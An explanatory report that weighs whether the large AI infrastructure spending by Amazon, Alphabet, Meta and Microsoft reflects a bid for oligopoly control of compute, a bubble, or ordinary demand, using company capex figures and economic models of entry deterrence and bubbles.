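# Is AI investment a bid for control of computing power or a bubble?

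## The two explanations and the spending they try to explain

Since ChatGPT became popular in 2022, a handful of technology companies have raised their spending on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI) to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People who follow the industry disagree about the reason. Some think the companies are buying lasting control over computing power and the customers who need it. Others think the boom is a bubble, in which managers and investors expect profits that will not come. A more ordinary possibility is that the companies are building to serve customers who are already waiting.

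Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Says Big Tech CEOs Are Betting* reports an exchange on X on 6 October 2026 in which two well-known sceptics argued over the first two views. Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, wrote that technology chiefs spend so wildly on data centres only because "they assume they will be granted an oligopoly" that is too big to fail. An oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate, and "too big to fail" usually means that a government would sooner rescue a company than let it collapse. Ed Zitron, who runs a research firm and writes against the AI industry, disagreed. He replied that the companies "have no hypergrowth ideas left" and will have nothing else for investors to look forward to once this era ends. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a disproportionate share of the demand for AI computing.

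Burry and Zitron disagree less than their exchange suggests. Burry wrote that the chief executives *assume* they will get an oligopoly. They could be wrong, so his claim is compatible with a bubble. Zitron described what managers need from their shareholders, which leaves open whether the managers believe in the returns. Burry's "only reason" is the boldest part of either post because it rules out demand from ordinary customers as a motive.

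### What the money buys and who spends it

All of this spending is meant to produce compute, the computing power that trains AI models and runs them for users. Compute comes from specialised chips in servers, which are housed in data centres that need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Companies record most of the outlay as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year. They record electricity mostly as a running cost, though they sign contracts for it years ahead.

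The larger share of the spending goes on chips and the machines around them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and the other 35% on data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' spending, quotes the statement. Microsoft spent about 75% of the quarter's capital budget on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Microsoft added 24 data centres in the same three months.

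The argument about control depends partly on how long the equipment and buildings last. Alphabet gives its servers a useful life of six years and its data centres seven to forty. Servers that have to be replaced every six years cannot by themselves let a company hold a market for decades. If the spending does buy lasting market power, that power has to come from something else, perhaps sites with a grid connection, customers who cannot easily leave, or being one of the few firms able to pay for the next round of investment.

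Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do most of the building. They are called hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale, and some counts add Oracle. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent out compute through their cloud businesses (AWS, Google Cloud and Azure), while Meta earns its money mainly from advertising in its own apps. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train leading models, are large customers of the clouds. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips, compete with the hyperscalers for some of the same work.

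### How much they spend, and how well the figures hold up

The companies give investors a forecast, known as guidance, of their capex for the year. Fitzgerald puts the combined guidance for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of October.

| Company | 2026 guidance at the start of the year ($bn) | 2026 guidance in October ($bn) | Third-quarter capex ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | about 220 | 78.7 |
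| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (an estimate) | about 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | at least 630 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier and 22% higher than in the second quarter. Spending for the first nine months totaled over $515 billion. Guidance fell slightly between July and October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the decline hardly reflects a loss of confidence.

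The companies' own statements support these numbers. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus net purchases of property and equipment, so those purchases came to $210.7 billion. That total is consistent with a forecast of about $220 billion for the calendar year, and it is $94.8 billion more than in the previous twelve months, an increase Amazon attributes primarily to AI. Microsoft's results release, *FY27 Q1*, deferred its forecasts to the earnings call. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that the finance chief, Amy Hood, gave both the $45.2 billion and the $170 billion figures on that call. For Meta, Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports the same quarterly figure and guidance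 as the table.

A good part of the annual total is still a forecast, though. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to reach its guidance, as Rijo (2026) also points out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The most it has spent in a quarter so far is $51.4 billion. By the same calculation, Meta would have to raise its quarterly spending from $34.9 billion to at least $49 billion.

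The four companies also measure capex slightly differently. Microsoft's $45.2 billion is its total capex; its cash capex for the quarter was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Meta's guidance includes principal repayments on finance leases, which are rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes. Amazon's guidance is for cash spending, whereas its quarterly figure in the table includes finance leases. A difference of five or six billion dollars between two totals therefore means very little.

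Larger errors are possible in both directions. The headline figure overstates spending on AI, because Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex, or about 65%. (Fitzgerald writes "over 73%", which his own figures do not support.)

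On the other hand, capex leaves out what the companies have promised to pay later. Meta's quarterly filing lists about $825 billion of future commitments, up from about $700 billion in July, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). About $355.7 billion of this is for data-centre and energy-facility leases that have not yet begun. Another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel on its own, including cloud compute and electricity, but also the manufacture of smart glasses. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not begun. Some of these sums will become capex in later years, so adding them to the guidance would count some dollars twice, but they show how hard it would now be for either company to stop spending.

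The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars. Gerut cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who uses a broader measure of technology infrastructure spending. Her figures rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

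### Three explanations, each of which could be false

Executives say they are building because customers are waiting for capacity. Microsoft still has "demand that exceeds supply", according to Hood. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up". On this demand explanation, firms build because they reasonably expect to sell the capacity at a profit without gaining new market power. Market power is the ability to hold prices well above cost without losing the business to a rival. This report uses the demand explanation as the benchmark for the other two.

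That explanation is false if the investment is profitable only at prices that competition would not allow, or only at a volume of sales that nothing in today's contracts and prices supports. Full data centres do not settle whether it is true, because a company can sell everything it builds at a price that never recovers the cost, or sell it to customers who will run out of money. Zitron's remark about OpenAI and Anthropic applies to the second case. The forecasts are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. Jassy expects AWS to become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. From its present annual rate of $184 billion, that requires growth of about 40% a year over five years or about 18% a year over ten.

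According to the compute-monopoly explanation, firms invest to gain lasting market power over compute and its users. Burry's word, "oligopoly", is more accurate than "monopoly", since four companies are spending on this scale and nobody expects a single seller. The explanation is false if the firms would have built about as much with no prospect of keeping rivals out or customers in. It concerns the firms' aims, so a failed bid for control would not refute it. A concentrated market in 2030 would not be enough to prove it either, because a firm can grow large by serving people well.

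The bubble explanation is that the investment rests on expected returns higher than the evidence available now can justify. A crash in 2028 would not by itself show that there had been a bubble in 2026, because reasonable bets sometimes lose. Nor would large profits from an unforeseeable discovery show that there had not been one. A careful forecast, built from present contracts, prices and costs, would refute the explanation if it yielded the return investors require. Much of the dispute is over what counts as a careful forecast.

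### Motives, share prices and profits

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three separate questions as one: why managers invest, whether investors price the companies correctly, and whether the investment will be profitable.

Zitron's reply shows how the first two can differ. If shareholders reward any company with a large AI programme, a manager who privately doubts the returns may still build, because the share price would fall if he stopped. The shareholders are then mistaken, and the manager is responding sensibly to their mistake. Conversely, the data centres may earn a decent return while investors lose money because they paid too much for the shares. Nobody will know for years whether the investment pays, and the answer will depend partly on luck.

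Another reason share prices are a poor guide to the data centres is that they reflect the value of whole companies. In late October Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and its shares fell almost 13%. Chittum attributes part of the alarm to slower growth in Google's search business. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether Alphabet's servers will earn back their cost.

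### Three critics with longer arguments

Other writers have developed positions similar to Burry's and Zitron's at length, but they do not all answer the same question.

The economist Cecilia Rikap has gone furthest in describing control through the cloud. In her book *The Rulers*, she argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rule modern capitalism and that almost all other firms must pay these "cloud hegemons" "intellectual rents" to compete. A rent is income from owning something that others cannot do without. *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, a review of the book in Jacobin, puts the three companies' share of the public cloud market at around 65%. It adds that most companies and even states that tried to avoid them gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind.

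Rikap describes a position that the three companies already hold. That position gives them a motive to invest in protecting it, but they also have a motive to build because they have so many cloud customers to serve. The compute-monopoly explanation requires evidence that the new data centres make it harder for customers to leave or for rivals to compete, not only that leaving is already hard. The three companies also account for only about four fifths of the combined guidance. The rest is Meta's, and control over cloud customers cannot explain much of it.

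Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, explains AI investment by the way the stock market values growth. Kilian summarises his argument in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, a review of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Investors pay a high price for each dollar of a growing company's profit because they expect larger profits later. Once growth stops, the company is "mature", the same profit is worth much less, and the shares drop. He argues that managers therefore always need a story about future growth, that AI is the current one, and that the marketing that frightens the public about jobs is meant for investors. Doctorow thinks many of those investors suspect a bubble but stay in because they hope to sell at the top.

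Doctorow has campaigned against technology monopolies for years, and his argument fits a monopolist best. A company with a tenth of its market can grow by taking customers from rivals, but one that already has nearly all of it must find a new market or admit that it is mature. His view therefore joins the two explanations. Burry sees an oligopoly as the goal of the spending, whereas Doctorow sees existing dominance as its cause. Doctorow's claim about returns is weaker. Kilian reports him as holding that the companies can never make a profit on such sums, which is hard to establish when the market's prices and costs change every few months. The growth-story argument does not depend on this claim, because managers could spend for the sake of the share price and still end up buying something useful.

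Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, doubts that the AI boom has to end in a crash. In *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), he shares the pessimism about sales and thinks AI is unlikely to recoup its vast capital costs as a consumer product. But he argues that it suits governments that want to watch their populations, because it can sift through almost any form of communication. If investors lose faith, governments may bail the industry out to protect their own power. He cites the car as a precedent. Many people in central Europe regarded it as dangerous and as a symbol of rich urbanites' contempt until the 1930s, when elites rebuilt the surroundings so thoroughly that living without a car became almost impossible.

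The argument overlooks organisations, the largest group of paying customers. Amazon's list of new cloud agreements includes Salesforce, Verizon and NATO, and whether such customers will pay enough is a separate question from whether consumers will. Kayser-Bril also explains why governments might rescue the industry but gives no example of one doing so. Still, he has found a real gap in the usual definition of a bubble. If investors count on a rescue and get one, they will have been right about their returns, even though sales never covered the cost of the data centres and taxpayers made up the difference. Burry's "too big to fail" relies on the same idea. Borrowing costs could show whether anyone is pricing in such a rescue.

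### When both explanations are true at once

A company can seek market power and also overestimate what that power is worth. The two explanations answer different questions, so there are four possible cases: both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is.

| | Present evidence supports the expected returns | Expected returns exceed what present evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
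| **The firm seeks no new market power** | It builds for customers it has good reason to expect (the demand explanation) | It builds for customers who are unlikely to come in such numbers (a plain bubble) |
| **The firm seeks new market power** | It makes a sound bid for control | It pays too much for control, or for control it will not get |

Burry's chief executives belong in the bottom row, and their column depends on whether their assumption is a good one. The companies in Doctorow's story belong in the right column, mostly in the top row. A single company may also fall into more than one cell. For example, its customers may have already paid for one data centre while it builds another mainly to keep a rival from having the site.

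Saying that control or a bubble "better explains" the spending can therefore only mean that one factor accounts for more of it. In an invented example, a company with inflated forecasts and some hope of market power spends $100 billion. With sober forecasts and no such hope, it would have spent $60 billion. The hope of market power alone would have added $15 billion, for a total of $75 billion, and inflated forecasts alone would have added $10 billion, for a total of $70 billion. The original $60 billion and these two increases add up to $85 billion. The company spends the remaining $15 billion only when both factors are present, because inflated forecasts also lead it to overestimate the value of market power.

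The joint part can be attributed to either explanation. Removing the hope of market power cuts spending by $30 billion, and removing the inflated forecasts instead cuts it by $25 billion. These cuts add up to $55 billion, but only $40 billion of the spending is above the sober baseline, so adding them overstates their combined effect. In this example, market power is the larger factor whether the joint part is included in both figures or left out of both. Ordinary demand is larger than the two factors together. If it accounted for $95 billion of the $100 billion, Burry and Zitron would be arguing about only $5 billion of spending.

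## Models in which building capacity keeps rivals out

A company that builds data centres has more compute to sell, but extra supply normally pushes prices down, and its rivals can build too. For the company to gain market power from this spending, as in Burry's oligopoly, building now has to make it harder for others to sell later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how this could happen under the name of entry deterrence, in which an incumbent (a firm already in the market) invests to make it unprofitable for a new rival to enter.

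### Capacity as a credible threat

The simplest way to deter a rival is to threaten a price war, but the threat fails if the rival can tell that the incumbent wouldn't carry it out. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, give an example in which an incumbent sells 1.5 units at $7 each and threatens to keep selling 1.5 if a rival enters. The price would then fall to $5 and the rival would earn nothing. But once the rival has entered, the incumbent makes more by cutting back to one unit at $6. The rival expects this, so it enters.

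Capacity can make the threat believable. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms deter entry when they hold enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, partly because they cannot undo the investment. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, the working paper for a 1980 article, studied how an established firm's decisions before a rival enters change what the rival expects afterwards.

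The argument depends on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Before an incumbent builds, it has to count the cost of capacity in the cost of each unit it plans to sell. Once it has built, that money is spent, and only running costs affect how much it sells. It will therefore keep selling at prices that would be too low for a firm that has not yet built.

Machado works through the combined theory in a set of lecture slides, *The Spence Dixit model*. The incumbent builds capacity first. The entrant sees how much the incumbent has built and decides whether to enter, and then both firms choose their output simultaneously. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output. A unit of capacity costs 30 and using it costs another 10, so a firm that has not built yet pays 40 a unit. A new firm also pays 100 to enter.

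With no potential rival, the incumbent builds 30 units, sells them at 70 each and earns 900. If it has built K units and a potential entrant expects it to use them all, the entrant's best reply is to build (60 − K)/2 units, and its profit before the entry cost is the square of that number. Against 30 units, the entrant would build 15 and earn 225, well above the entry cost of 100. To keep it out, the incumbent has to build 40 units, because the entrant's best reply is then to build 10 and earn 100, which only covers the entry cost.

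| Situation | Incumbent builds | Entrant builds | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit after entry cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No possible rival | 30 | – | 70 | 900 | – |
| Incumbent builds first and lets the entrant in | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 125 |
| Incumbent keeps the entrant out | 40 | 0 | 60 | 800 | 0 if it had entered |

Keeping the rival out costs the incumbent 100 compared with a monopoly that nobody threatens, but this incumbent does face a threat, and it would earn only 450 if it let the rival in.

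The incumbent would also carry out its threat. If a rival entered with 10 units, the price would fall to 50, but each unit costs the incumbent only 10 to run, so its most profitable output would still be 40 units. If it had not yet paid for its capacity, it would choose 25 units.

The incumbent sells all 40 units at a price 50% above cost. Full data centres are therefore consistent with entry deterrence. Jassy's remark that customers are "gobbling up" Amazon's chips fits this model as well as it fits the demand explanation.

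Idle data centres would not settle the question either, since they could be meant to deter rivals or be left over from a bubble. Spence allowed for an incumbent that keeps some of its plant unused until a rival appears. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, objects that, when demand is certain, spare capacity deters nobody if the incumbent would also leave it idle after entry. Other models give incumbents a reason to hold it. Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, find that an incumbent may hold idle capacity when firms compete on price and need time to build. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, finds that idle capacity can be useful strategically when demand is about to grow, a condition that seems to fit AI.

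Deterrence does not always hurt customers. It does in the table, where they pay 60 with deterrence and 55 without it. In Holt and Scheffman's example, the price is the same either way, and the economy as a whole gains because the investment that keeps the rival out also lowers the incumbent's running costs.

### How easily deterrence fails

The result depends largely on the entry cost. If it were above 225, the rival would stay out even if the incumbent ignored the threat of entry. Below 100, deterrence fails because the incumbent would run at most 40 units once it had a rival. With an entry cost of 64, for example, the incumbent would need 44 units to keep the rival out. It would leave four of them idle after entry, and the rival would earn 100, more than its entry cost. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, draws a related distinction for competition law.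 Economies of scale that involve sunk costs may create an entry barrier, whereas sunk costs without economies of scale may discourage entrants but not count as a barrier.

A high entry cost is plausible for a firm that wants to offer a full cloud service or a cluster of chips large enough to train a leading model. It is less plausible for a firm that only rents out chips, which can start with one building and add another when the first is full. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have already entered the chip rental market.

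The entrant can also commit by building first. If it builds before the incumbent chooses its output, it does better with 15 units than with 10. The incumbent then cuts back to 37.5 units, the price is 47.5, and the entrant makes a profit of 12.5 after paying to enter. The incumbent's 40 units were only just enough to keep the entrant out, and this small change in the order of moves makes them insufficient.

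Nobody knows how much compute AI will need in 2030, and Maskin shows that such uncertainty makes deterrence harder. Suppose both firms have to build before they know demand, the price is equally likely to be 20 higher or 20 lower than expected, and a rival builds 10 units regardless. If demand is high, the incumbent runs everything and the price is 70. If demand is low, it holds back 10 units, which raises the price from 30 to 40. The rival can then expect an average price of 55, compared with 50 without uncertainty, and an expected profit of 50 after the entry cost instead of zero. The incumbent would have to build more to keep the rival out, which lowers the return on deterrence. Maskin's proof covers small amounts of uncertainty, and he argues that the same reasoning applies whether firms compete on quantity or on price.

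Huberts, Dawid, Huisman and colleagues (2019), in *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment*, let firms choose when to build as well as how much. In their model, demand changes unpredictably, and the incumbent keeps rivals out by investing earlier, and in a smaller amount, than it would if no rival could enter. If they are right, how early the hyperscalers invest is better evidence of an attempt to keep rivals out than how much they spend.

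All these models also assume that the entrant knows what the incumbent has built and what it costs to run. Wilson (1987), in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, warns that such results often do not hold when firms keep some information private. Hyperscalers announce their budgets every quarter, but a rival cannot tell from a budget what an hour of computing costs a hyperscaler.

An incumbent that wants to keep rivals out builds until the remaining customers are not worth serving. Microsoft, however, says it has more demand than it can supply, and every customer it turns away might go to a neocloud. This shortage is evidence that deterrence has not worked so far, but only weak evidence about what Microsoft wants, because late deliveries have held it back. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, an incumbent trying to deter entry also limits advertising that enlarges the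 whole market, because a larger market attracts rivals. Jassy's public forecast of a trillion-dollar cloud business fits somewhat poorly with that strategy, though he was speaking to investors and may have cared more about them than about deterring rivals.

### How long the commitment lasts

A firm that has sunk its money into equipment is committed only until the equipment wears out. In *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, Eaton and Lipsey (1980) argued that capital's power to keep rivals out depends critically on its durability, which economists had largely ignored. In *Capital, Commitment, and Entry Equilibrium* (1981), they extended the argument from durability to the nature of capital more generally. *Short-Run Commitment, Fixed Costs, and Natural Monopolies*, a section of the book *Dynamic Models of Oligopoly*, shows that in the limiting case of their model, the value of being the incumbent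 falls to zero as the commitment gets shorter.

In the numerical example, when the incumbent has to replace its capacity, a unit again costs it 40, the same as it costs the entrant, so its threat to produce 40 units is no longer credible. The incumbent can avoid this by replacing equipment before it needs to, or by buying equipment that lasts longer than is economical. Eaton and Lipsey expect firms with market power to do such things in a broad range of cases.

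AI data centres combine long and short commitments, since a building can outlast several generations of servers. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 30, with 20 for chips and 10 for the building and its power connection, roughly in line with Alphabet's split of its spending. When the chips need replacing, the incumbent still has the building, so its total cost per unit is 30, against 40 for the entrant. This advantage would not keep the entrant out. The incumbent would produce about 27 units and the entrant about 17, and the entrant would earn 278 before paying its fixed cost of 100.

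This exaggerates the weakness, because no hyperscaler has to replace all its chips at once. It buys new ones every quarter, so at any time most of its chips are partway through their useful lives. But its hold on the market then lasts only as long as it keeps buying, and a rival may doubt that it will. Holt and Scheffman point out that an entrant has the advantage of deciding everything from scratch, so sinking money early is risky if technology changes. For example, an entrant that waits for a better chip avoids paying for the old one.

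Chips may also be a smaller sunk cost than their price, because an owner can sell them or rent them out. A half-finished building or an electricity contract is harder to get out of. Land, buildings and power contracts therefore matter more to the compute-monopoly explanation than their share of the budget suggests.

### Several incumbents at once

The example has a single incumbent, but three of the hyperscalers rent out compute. If one of them paid to keep a newcomer out, the other two would benefit without paying. Each might therefore leave it to the others, in which case no one would deter the newcomer.

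Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that incumbents do not underinvest in this way, even though each acts only for itself. Capacity earns money for whoever owns it, so no incumbent is eager to leave the building to another. They may even build too much and end up with lower profits than if they had let the newcomer in. Suppose there are two incumbents and the entry cost is lowered to 9, so that they need 54 units between them to keep a rival out. If each builds 27, each earns 162. An incumbent that cut back would let the rival in and earn at most 136, so neither wants to do so. If both had built 20 and accepted the rival, each would have earned 200.

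Competition among incumbents can keep a newcomer out even when none of them is trying to. With the earlier entry cost of 100, two incumbents that ignored the threat of entry would build 20 units each. Their total of 40 is the same amount that the lone incumbent built to deter entry. Four such firms would build 48 in total. If no new company breaks into large-scale cloud computing, the cause may simply be that the existing ones compete hard.

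Some researchers doubt that incumbents will each do their share to keep rivals out. Gilbert and Vives assumed identical products, but *Essays in industrial organization*, a Purdue University dissertation, shows that when products differ, incumbents can end up letting a rival in even though all of them would have earned more by keeping it out. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) also expect incumbents to leave deterrence to one another, and conclude that a merger can make them spend more on it.

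Much then depends on how similar customers find the clouds. An hour on a given chip is much the same product whoever rents it out, so Gilbert and Vives's result applies better to plain chip rental. It applies less well to selling databases, security and AI models together with the compute, where each cloud offers something different. Meta hardly fits either version, because an advertising business gains little from keeping a newcomer out of a rental market that the other three supply.

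### Buying up what rivals need

A large firm can also gain by raising the costs of a rival that stays in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a dominant firm competing with small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less and the market price goes up, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. The dominant firm can raise their costs by, for example, buying up an input that everybody needs.

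The dominant firm usually pays more for the input as well. In Salop and Scheffman's model the strategy is profitable if

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in own average cost > 1 + (ε ÷ εₛ) ÷ (1 − σ)

Here ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms raise their output in response to the same rise, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If ε is 1, εₛ is 2 and the dominant firm has half the market, the right-hand side is 2. The dominant firm then profits from buying anything that raises its rivals' costs by more than twice as much as its own. When customers have few alternatives, ε is small and the strategy is more easily profitable.

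In AI, the inputs a firm could most obviously secure to keep rivals out are chips, the memory used with them, and grid connections. Manufacturers cannot quickly expand the supply of chips or memory, so if a hyperscaler reserves a large part of next year's output, a smaller firm has to pay more or wait. Grid connections are even scarcer, because a region's network can serve only a limited number of large sites until someone builds more lines and power stations.

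These purchases hurt rivals more than the buyer only if the buyer is protected from higher prices. A company that fixed its price years ahead is protected, and one that designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, is partly protected, although it still needs memory and electricity. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea to a 1968 article by Oliver Williamson about a dispute in American mining. According to Salop and Scheffman, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt the small firms most, because they relied more on labour and the dominant firms more on machines. In AI, higher prices for some inputs may instead hurt the largest firms most. A hyperscaler that buys the most chips loses the most when chip prices rise, unless its contracts protect it.

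Salop and Scheffman consider raising rivals' costs more credible than a price war. The rival does not have to leave the market, the dominant firm does not need more money than its victim, and profits can rise at once because the rival cuts its output quickly. They list research races as one possible method. A less efficient firm that has to match the leader's spending may suffer more than the leader does.

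This strategy is hard to distinguish from ordinary buying, because any large order in a tight market raises the price for everyone else, whatever the buyer intends. Better evidence would be a company hoarding chips it cannot install, paying a supplier not to serve others, or holding a grid connection without building. Even then, customers might not be much worse off. *Competitive foreclosure* finds that firms trying to cut off their rivals pay more for inputs and buy more of them in total. The extra output offsets some, and in some cases all, of the harm from their market power.

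### Low prices first and high prices later

A company that builds capacity early can also profit from switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. High switching costs lead to lock-in, where customers depend on their current supplier. A company with plenty of capacity could sell it at low prices now and raise them once customers are locked in.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) begins with a model in which locking in a customer gains the seller nothing. Suppose that two suppliers can each provide a year of computing at a cost of 10, and that a customer would lose 3 by switching between them. In the second year, the customer's supplier can charge just under 13, because switching would mean paying the rival 10 and losing 3. Both suppliers anticipate this, so they compete the first-year price down to 7. The customer pays 20 over the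 two years, which is what the service costs to supply. Farrell and Klemperer do not consider the first-year price predatory, although it is below cost.

They also call such simple models misleading. In practice, early competition often fails to return all of the later profit to customers, and suppliers with established customers have less reason to compete for each other's. They think switching costs are, on balance, more likely to raise prices than to lower them. They also think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility tends to be more profitable, especially for a firm that already has many customers.

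Switching costs shut out some new rivals and help others. A rival that needs to win the incumbents' customers has to pay them enough to cover the cost of switching. But an incumbent that charges everyone the same price will hesitate to cut it to win a few new customers, because it would earn less from all its existing ones. A small rival can then attract the new customers with a lower price. This describes the neoclouds' opportunity rather well. The AI market is growing so fast that much of the business is new, so a rival can grow large without taking customers from the incumbents.

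Rivals have less of an opening with customers who already keep their data with one of the large clouds. Farrell and Klemperer call the trouble of buying related products from different sellers "shopping costs", and they argue that these costs put a newcomer with a single product at a disadvantage. A bank that stores its records with Microsoft has a reason to run its AI there too, even if it has never bought AI before.

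Contracts can hold customers in a similar way. Holt and Scheffman discuss agreements in which buyers promise to stay with the incumbent as long as it matches a newcomer's price. These agreements can protect the incumbent's sales when a rival arrives, but perhaps only until they expire.

Low introductory prices are an expensive tactic during a shortage, because the cloud provider could rent the same chips to someone else at the full rate. If hyperscalers are using this tactic, the discounts should go to customers who are likely to grow and will find it hard to switch providers later, such as young AI companies. Discounts on work that customers could quickly move elsewhere would be difficult to explain this way.

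### When the sacrifice pays

None of these strategies works well if the firm or its customers can easily reverse their decisions. An incumbent's data centres would not deter a rival if the incumbent could sell them at cost as soon as the rival arrived. Low introductory prices are wasted on customers who can switch freely, and hoarding chips stops hurting rivals once the owner starts selling them.

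Building capacity to keep rivals out also requires rivals that low prices or high costs can discourage, or at least weaken, and many firms may not fit that description. Low rental rates could discourage an investor from building a neocloud, but they matter less to a company like Meta, which wants compute for its own products. A rival with enough money and a strong enough belief in AI may build even when a sober calculation would favor staying out. The Spence–Dixit model assumes that entrants calculate correctly, so the same optimism that feeds a bubble would undermine entry deterrence.

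Finally, the firm has to earn back what it gave up. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, but overbuilding and low introductory prices usually bring losses or thinner profits first. At a required return of 10% a year, a company that gives up $10 billion today needs about $16 billion of extra profit in five years. By then, Alphabet would have nearly finished writing off a server it bought today. To earn that profit, the company must be able to charge more than the cost of new supply without prompting anyone to build that supply. Even a very large market share will not recover what the company gave up if competition keeps the price of compute close to its cost.

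## Models in which investors expect too much

In the Spence–Dixit model, an incumbent knows how much customers will buy and how a rival will respond. Most models of bubbles drop that assumption, and some investors misjudge customers, rivals or the next investor. The models differ in who makes the mistake, and in a few of them prices soar and collapse even though nobody makes one.

### Price and fundamental value

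Economists usually define a bubble by splitting an asset's price in two:

price = fundamental value + bubble

An asset's fundamental value is what its future payments are worth today, after a discount for waiting and for risk. The bubble is the amount by which the price exceeds that value. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of ways to diagnose an AI bubble, starts from this definition. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, the payments will grow by 5% a year for ever, and investors require a return of 10%. Its fundamental value is 5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100. If it sells for $130, the bubble is $30.

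A data centre has no daily market price, but its cost can be used instead. If a company spends $10 billion on a site whose future earnings are worth $7 billion according to a careful forecast, it has overpaid by $3 billion.

### Why a price can stay too high

An investor may knowingly pay $130 for a share worth $100 in order to sell it later for more. Economists call this a rational bubble. It can last only if the extra $30 also earns the return investors require. At 10%, the $30 must grow to $33 after a year. If the bubble has a one-in-five chance of bursting each year, the $30 must grow to $41.25 if it survives the year, a rise of 37.5%. The bubble therefore makes up a growing share of the price, which rises faster and faster until the bubble bursts.

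A rational bubble can't form where something caps the price. If manufacturers can make more servers, nobody will pay far above the cost of a new one for long, so the theory applies much better to shares than to equipment. Standard growth models rule out such bubbles even in shares. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2026) traces this to an assumption that share prices and dividends grow at the same rate. Without that assumption, the spread of a technology used across the economy can produce a bubble even in shares that pay dividends. All the investors in that model expect the bubble to collapse eventually.

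Extrapolation is a simpler mistake. If a company's payments have recently grown by 7% a year and investors assume they always will, they value the $100 share at $167. Their forecast is wrong, but they don't need to find a more foolish buyer, and disappointing results can correct the forecast.

Prices can also be too high when investors are right on average. *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) reviews models in which disagreement causes bubbles. Suppose half the investors think a share is worth $130 and the other half think it is worth $70. If the pessimists have no way to bet against the share, they stay out of the market, and the optimists can push the price to $130. The usual way to bet against a share is to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. This is easy with a large listed company such as Microsoft, although a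 short seller can run out of money before the price falls. It is hard with a private start-up whose shares barely trade, so disagreement is a better explanation for high private valuations than for the hyperscalers' share prices.

Credit gives investors another reason to overpay. Suppose a project will bring in either $200 or nothing, with equal odds, so it is worth about $100. A developer who can borrow the full price and walk away from the loan can profit from paying any price below $200, ignoring interest, because the lender takes the loss if the project fails. Lenders would agree to this only if they could not see or control the risk, or if they expected a rescue. Wang and Chen think credit becomes important for AI if companies borrow for much of their capex or if suppliers fund their own customers. Amazon's operations still covered about 80% of its net capital spending in the year to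 September, so its shareholders would bear most of any loss on that spending.

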